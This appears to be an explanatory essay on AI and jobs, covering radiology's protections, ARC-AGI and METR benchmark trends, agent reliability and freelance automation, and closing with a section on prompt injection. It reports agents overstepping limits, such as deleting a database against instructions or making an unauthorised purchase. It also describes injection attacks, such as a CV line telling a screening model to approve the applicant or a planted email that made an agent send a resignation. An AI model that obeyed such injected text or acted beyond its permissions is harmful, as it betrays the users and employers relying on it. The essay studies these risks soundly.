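Herpfer concludes from radiology that most jobs are "probably going to be reasonably safe" in the medium run, unless AI leaps to artificial general intelligence. Mousa is more careful, but she also thinks many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs resemble radiology. Those jobs may have similarly varied tasks, but far fewer combine a licence, expensive liability and growing demand.

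Content moderation, which Mousa offers as a contrast, has little of this protection. Moderators don't need a licence, wrong decisions rarely do much harm, and machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Taxi drivers need licences, but California could also issue permits for driverless cars. A licence protects a job only while the law or whoever pays for the work requires a licensed person to do it. Software developers and most office workers don't have this protection.

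Radiologists also have professional bodies that regulators listen to. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to delay creating an approval route for autonomous AI, arguing that the technology was not close to safe enough (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They may well have been right about safety, but they were also defending their members' work. Call-centre staff have no comparable body to represent them.

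### If a model could do the whole job

CheXNet's result puts t1 at about 2017 for one narrow reading task on test images, but t1 has not arrived for the job as a whole. Suppose it did, and a general model outperformed radiologists at everything except procedures that need hands.

The technical obstacles would be gone by definition. The other 64% of the job would no longer protect radiologists, because the model would do that as well. Herpfer accepts this, since he says the job survives until AI can do all of its tasks. Growing demand would not help much either, because it keeps radiologists employed only while each extra scan takes some of their time. If the model could handle the extra scans alone, a shortage of doctors would be a reason to buy it. Interventional radiologists, who carry out procedures guided by scans, would keep that work, but many of their colleagues would have no similar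 work.

The human-set limits would remain, at least at first, though they differ in strength. Insurers would probably relax their exclusions if the model made fewer costly errors than doctors, even if they still worried about one fault affecting thousands of patients. FDA clearance would take longer, but the agency is already considering how to regulate such devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper, which does not change any rules, proposes stricter requirements for generative AI devices with greater autonomy and medical importance. It also proposes to assess their competence in a way loosely modelled on doctors' training, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

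The requirement that a doctor perform the final reading would probably last longest, because changing it means changing how public insurance pays for care, and radiologists would fight that. It could easily survive past 2031. But it requires only that some doctor sign each report. A hospital could comply with far fewer radiologists if each approved many more of the model's reports, and at $571,000 a year per post, it would have a strong reason to try.

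## Abstract reasoning tests: how long technical barriers lasted

It is easier to tell when AI models became able to solve abstract reasoning puzzles than when computers became able to drive, which depends on the city, the weather and how much remote help is allowed. Researchers test each new model on the same kinds of puzzle and publish the scores, which show when models started to pass. Most people can solve the puzzles without training, so the early failures looked like evidence that the models lacked something basic.

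### Puzzles nobody can practise for

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the best-known of these tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It is now called ARC-AGI-1, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

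In one of the puzzles, the solver sees several pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair contains a scatter of small shapes, and the second contains only the shape that appears most often in the first. The solver has to work out this rule without being told it. They then get a new scatter of shapes and have to draw the matching second grid, choosing its height and width and getting every square correct. Other puzzles involve completing a symmetrical pattern or continuing a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. Solving the puzzles requires only basic ideas, such as counting and the fact that an object still exists when something covers it.

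Chollet thought AI researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns something new, instead of how skilled it is at a particular task. With unlimited training data, developers can make a program as skilled as they like at chess or a video game, even superhuman, but that skill shows little about how the program would perform on an unfamiliar task. Each of his puzzles is therefore unique and comes with only about three examples. He wrote that the test "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique", including deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

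His argument was more about novelty than size, but it implies that giving the same methods more data and computing power would not be enough. He suggested more tentatively that a program able to solve the puzzles could also do a wide range of useful human tasks. He called this highly speculative and warned that someone might find an unintelligent shortcut.

### Three versions of the test

ARC-AGI-1 remained a barrier for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. Most entrants used similar methods for the next three years, while language models grew far larger without getting much better at the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the foundation, reports that in March 2026 the latest models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered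 without reasoning first.

OpenAI's o3 made a breakthrough on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, a preview version solved 75% of them at a cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000 per puzzle. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% at 49 cents per puzzle, about 1/400 of what o3 cost for the same score.

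The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but solvers have to combine several rules, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The best AI score was 3.0% in May 2025. In December, ARC Prize put the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026.

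Scores rose so fast that researchers' claims about them went out of date before publication. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reported that large language models scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-2 and treated this as proof that broad knowledge and reasoning are separate challenges. The best score had passed 80% a month earlier.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released that same March, replaces the still grids with short games. The model sees a grid, presses a key or selects a square, and sees the result. It gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment even what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

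The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model needed and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If the human needed 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 40 gets about 6%. A model that finishes every game can therefore still score low, and the squaring can make gradual improvement look sudden.

The best score at release was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 30.2% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in early September. Squaring probably explains only a little of this rise. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, once a leading model understands a game, it generally needs about as many moves as a person,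 so most of the gain must come from understanding more games.

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. With OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also lists several scores above 97% from October and November, including 100% for GPT-6.2, but doesn't name the harness used. Its September entry for Astra is the 99.9% result, so the later scores may not be comparable with 62.7%.

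In October, DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, still below the score Google had reached eight months earlier, and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Technical barriers can evidently last longer for people who rely on open-weight models, including those who want to run a model without its developer's restrictions.

### What changed in the models

Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. For o1 and o3, OpenAI added reinforcement learning on reasoning. In this method, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding exercises. The model writes out many step-by-step attempts, the program marks the results, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. After enough rounds, the model tends to try an idea and go back if it fails, which is much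 of what an unfamiliar puzzle requires.

A model that has learned to reason like this can also use more computing power on each answer by working longer before answering. o3 gained 13 percentage points this way, for at least five times the price. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum, although it oddly scored 35.2% with reasoning off. The run at the maximum setting was also the cheapest. It cost $26,098, compared with $49,791 with reasoning off, perhaps because a model that reasons first wastes fewer moves.

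The 2020 winner relied entirely on search, an older method that tries many candidate solutions and keeps those that fit. In later systems, a language model proposes a solution, tests it and revises it. ARC Prize credits these refinement systems with part of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Competition teams also used test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on the puzzle it is trying to solve. This method raised the competition record on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024. A team from the chip company Nvidia combined test-time training with artificially generated puzzles to win the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 24% at 20 cents a puzzle.

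Chollet's doubts about the methods of 2019 have held up well. He even sketched a solver that would write small programs in a special language for grids, and Astra made up its own code-like shorthand to keep track of the games. But being right about those methods didn't let anyone predict how long the barrier would last, because researchers changed the methods. Levy and Murnane's argument about driving had the same weakness.

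The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, argues that the new methods work only where the model already knows a lot about the subject and a program can check the answers exactly. If this is right, work without a quick test of success, such as advising a couple on a divorce, should take longer to automate than programming.

### Months from launch to 80%

Two other tests help show whether ARC-AGI is typical. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many academic subjects. Its scores are hard to compare because companies report them both with and without web search.

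| Test | Launch | First score of at least 80% | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026 | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 or earlier | 14 at most |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | No confirmed date | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Not by early September 2026 (62.7%) | More than 5 |

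The lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but there are only a handful of tests, and the later ones appeared when models were already much better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so very low first scores are part of the design. Narayanan's complaint about Moravec's paradox applies here too, since designers choose what to test and don't build prominent tests from tasks that models already do well.

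Even so, 11 to 14 months is less than the 18 months that the insurance adjuster in the invented example needed to retrain. The technical barrier alone would have given her enough time only if she had started before the test existed, though she would also have had whatever time employers took to adopt the system.

### How forecasters did

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compared recent scores with the expectations of its panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. It concluded that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

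Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, its designers expected that AI might need far more moves than people, even in games it solved. But six months later Astra, in its higher-scoring set-up, used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. This comparison makes Astra look slightly better than the official scoring would, because that scoring, as The Decoder described it at launch, used the second-best of ten players, a harder standard than the median.

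Simply extrapolating from recent scores gave a better forecast. In July, Alberto noted in the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from 0.43% to 7.8% in about three months. He remarked that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. That now looks about right, although there were too few data points to put much trust in the forecast at the time.

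Car executives predicted driverless taxis years too early, while the institute's experts expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did. One likely reason is that failing a puzzle does little harm. Developers can let a model fail millions of times in training, and 85% is a very good score on the test, whereas a taxi that could handle only 85% of junctions would be useless.

### Training for the test

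Developers can train a model for a test if a program can mark the answers. François Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish the puzzles it uses for official scores. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can get round this by having a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles look much like ones the model has already seen.

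The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without saying what the numbers stood for. The model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it does not show how much of the score came from that.

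There are similar doubts about Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and roughly tied with two other models. It worked out the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The ARC Prize Foundation attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to stronger logical reasoning. Better reasoning and familiarity with the format may both have contributed, and Anthropic has not said how it achieved the gain.

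An earlier experiment with Duke University shows how badly preparation for one game can transfer to another. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built it a special harness but, according to The Decoder, 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Faulty questions and changed sets

Faulty questions can make a barrier seem to last longer than it did. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had checks that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 are 16% of the whole set, so even a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Because the test has flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them, it is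 a poor guide to when AI became able to program.

Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath. Its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The best score in July 2025, about 5%, was on the original set, while Astra's 97.6% in September 2026 was on the corrected one. The corrections could not explain most of a rise that large, but they make the 14 months in the table less exact than they look. ARC-AGI-3's launch scores changed too. The Decoder first reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6, half the figure in the foundation's revised paper.

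### From a puzzle to a job

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Passing the test does not give a t1 for any occupation.

Price would also put many employers off for now. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost $26,098. The run excluded the 25 public games, so it covered at most 110 games and cost at least $237 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted. But the cost of scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 400-fold in eleven months, and another fall of that size would make Astra much cheaper than the testers.

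## Reliability on long tasks

Suppose two bookkeeping programs each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. One always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, and the other fails on a random tenth. The company can give the foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and let the first program process the rest unchecked. With the second program, the clerk has to check every invoice, which may take almost as long as processing them by hand.

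The two programs would get the same score on a test like ARC-AGI, which counts correct answers, but only the first is reliable, meaning it performs consistently and predictably. A system can therefore be capable enough for a job at its best and still be of little use to an employer who wants it to work unsupervised.

### How small errors add up

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To do so 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

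| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task, but agents can often correct their mistakes. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine mistakes in ten, mistakes remain on only 0.1% of steps, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, attributes models' growing ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

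An early error can also ruin the work that follows. An agent that misreads its instructions at step three of a 100-step task may carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates task length to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of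 success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete.

The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

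The 80% horizons are much shorter, though METR finds that they grow at a similar rate. METR estimates Mythos Preview's at about 3 hours 6 minutes, while the author Ramez Naam puts it at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On either figure, the 50% horizon is at least four times as long. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, as they would with independent errors, it would be only 3.1 times as long (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% is therefore harder than this calculation implies, probably because some short tasks are difficult for reasons unrelated to length.

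Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 support the same conclusion. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an 80% horizon is an average over tasks, and does not show whether an agent will do the same task correctly twice.

### How far to trust the trend

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can usually mark the results. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. METR also bases its estimates of how long tasks take humans on people who are new to the project. Employees who know the code could often finish sooner, so a task METR rates at eight hours may take them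 much less than a day.

The set of tasks has also become too easy. METR increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. With few hard tasks left, the results depend more on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

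The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

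Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may have come from this easier range, which today's best models have already passed.

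METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

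### From three hours to a working week

If the trend continues, then between June 2027 and May 2028 an agent would start to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. Forty hours is about 12.9 times 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.7 doublings. Counting from March 2026, those doublings would take 15 months at four months each, which is roughly the recent rate, or 26 months at the older rate of seven months each.

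But an agent that fails on one in five week-long tasks still needs a lot of supervision. The table extends the calculation to higher success rates, assuming a constant failure rate per hour of work.

| Success rate on 40-hour tasks | Doublings needed | Months at four per doubling | Months at seven per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.7 | 15 | 26 |
| 90% | 4.8 | 19 | 33 |
| 99% | 8.2 | 33 | 57 |

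Even the latest of these dates, December 2030, is just inside the near term. The last two rows are probably optimistic, since the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant failure rate implies. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. However, it expects that horizon to follow a similar trend.

There is some reason to take the faster dates seriously. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a researcher now at METR writes that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative within weeks.

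Evidence from inside AI companies points to later dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing the code that runs finished models.

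Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and he puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, but this can't explain all of it, since an expert in the field may work at most ten times as fast as the people METR timed.

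Starting from 16 minutes instead of three hours, an agent needs 7.2 doublings to reach 40 hours. That takes 29 months at the faster rate and 51 at the slower one, which would put 80% success on week-long tasks between early 2029 and early 2031. Naam thinks progress on real work is slower than either rate. If he is right, unreliability could protect many jobs throughout the near term, even while scores on tidier tasks keep rising. But he has only a few months of data from one company on how fast agents are improving at real work, and the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is not slow.

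### Doing the same task five times

A horizon measures how often agents succeed on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately by testing 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

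They ran each task five times and calculated twelve metrics, which cover four qualities:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets similar results from repeated attempts
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does

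Outcome consistency, one of the twelve, is the mean of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent with 50% accuracy scores 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task (*p* is always 0.5), but 1 if it always solves the same half of the tasks and never the others (*p* is always 1 or 0). An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, like the bookkeeping program with random errors, scores 0.64, while one that always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and solves the rest scores 1.

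Five attempts give only a rough estimate of *p*. An agent whose true success rate is 50% will often get the same result on four or five attempts by chance, so its measured score would average 0.2 instead of 0. The metric therefore makes erratic agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. It also gives a high score to an agent that fails every time, so it means little without the accuracy score.

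Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success better and broke fewer rules, but their outcomes remained inconsistent. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

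This is compatible with METR's paper, which credits greater reliability for much of the progress, because the two use "reliability" differently. METR means that agents make fewer mistakes that ruin a task, which raises their average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues try to remove the effect of average success and measure what remains. Agents can improve a lot in METR's sense while a user still cannot tell which of today's tasks the agents will get wrong.

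Greater capability will eventually make agents consistent on any fixed set of tasks, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But people respond to better agents by giving them harder work, on which the agents again succeed only some of the time. So users may keep meeting unreliable agents for as long as there is harder work to hand over.

The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and it relied on a language model to judge the safety results. The newest models it tested are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so its results don't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Two of its authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, view AI as a normal technology, and slow progress on reliability would support that view. However, anyone can repeat the tests on newer models.

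### Freelance projects

Tests that use whole pieces of paid work are somewhat messier than METR's tasks. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses projects that clients commissioned from freelancers. It includes 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). People compare each AI result with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

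The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, evidently because the Center first published a slightly higher figure. These results predate Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and at this pace they may already be well out of date.

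Some of the increase came from a better harness. The Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The Decoder values the projects at $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. At the full $150 per project, a client would pay about $950 for each acceptable result and would still have to identify which ones were acceptable.

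This checking is hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's ratings of older models. The judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, while people accepted 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model alongside an attractive picture from an image generator. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems still struggle to do.

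Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Fable 5 can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but current models cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The projection to 40 hours therefore does not apply to freelance work in general, where the obstacle is more often a missing skill than accumulated errors. A high score also would not mean that a profession had disappeared. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, while a large part of many jobs is working out what the client wants.

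### Two rejected papers

AI research is a useful test of long, open-ended work, and it also bears on whether AI systems could improve themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. One was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing credits. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

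The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed faulty machines without help, except for one bug in the harness. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The papers failed because of poor judgment early on, which the agents never corrected. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. The agents had AI reviewers criticise their drafts, and those reviewers found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent. Both papers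 also broke the conference's page limit, although the agents had explicit instructions about length.

These failures differ from the random errors assumed in the 99% calculation. Fixing every technical error along the way does not help an agent that chose the wrong approach on the first day and will not reconsider it. If long tasks mostly fail like this, reducing errors per step would improve reliability less than the calculation suggests.

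Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness gave similar results, but the researchers have not yet tested Fable 5, Opus 5 or later models. METR's November results suggest that the weakness persists. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

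However, AI can have a large effect without working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, even though researchers were mainly using it as an assistant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding properly. But it fits with Rabanser and colleagues' point that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a good assistant if somebody reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

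### Damage from unreliable agents

Unreliability protects workers because an employer can replace a person only if the agent succeeds nearly every time, or if checking it costs less than the person's wages. It gives much less protection against harm, because an agent too unreliable to run a business unsupervised can still damage one if it has enough access. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's permission.

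The same arithmetic applies to an attacker. If an agent succeeds at breaking into a computer system only 5% of the time, no company would use it to test security unsupervised. But an attacker who can make 60 independent attempts has a 95% chance that at least one works, and can ignore the 57 or so failures unless they alert the defenders.

For ordinary users, the danger is that rare failures are hard to find in advance. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have a good average. If an agent deletes important data in one of every 1,000 runs when nobody gives it hostile instructions, it would have about a 90% chance of getting through a 100-run trial without incident. A company that then used it for 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of losing data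 at least once, and its staff might well have stopped checking the agent's work by then.

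## Prompt injection: an unsolved flaw that did not stop deployment

Suppose a company has a language model score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a sentence telling the model to approve him. A human recruiter would disregard the sentence, but the model may follow it and put him through to interview. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is worse than an accidental error in one respect, because an attacker chooses when it happens and what the model does next.

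The model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's CV as one continuous text and predicts what should come next. Nothing in the text reliably marks which parts have authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared this in December 2025 with an older flaw that let attackers slip commands into databases through web forms. Programmers can fix that flaw by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs a visitor's text as a command. David C explains that current language models have no such separation to enforce.

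### Whether anyone can fix it

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before (Willison (2022), *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*). Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". He wanted to be confident that he could secure software built on language models before he shipped any.

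Three years later, the experts were not much more hopeful. David C thinks it is very possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection, and he advises them to limit the damage instead. He adds that a language model may not be suitable for a job if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and concedes that the agent gives attackers more to target. In the company's own demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

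The security writer Bruce Schneier is equally pessimistic about a general solution but sees fast progress in specific cases (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). One of his readers objected that a different kind of model might separate instructions from outside text. The objection is fair because the NCSC's argument covers only current designs, but those are the designs companies are deploying.

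### Failure rates in 2026

The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from it.

| Published by | Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
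| Anthropic, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

The two companies' figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. Each company's own figures show a large improvement within a few months. If Sol's 15 attempts were independent, a 3.1% chance per attempt would give the attacker a 38% chance of succeeding at least once. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so a company using the model may learn little about its own risk from the average.

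An agent's vulnerability also depends heavily on where it works. In February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

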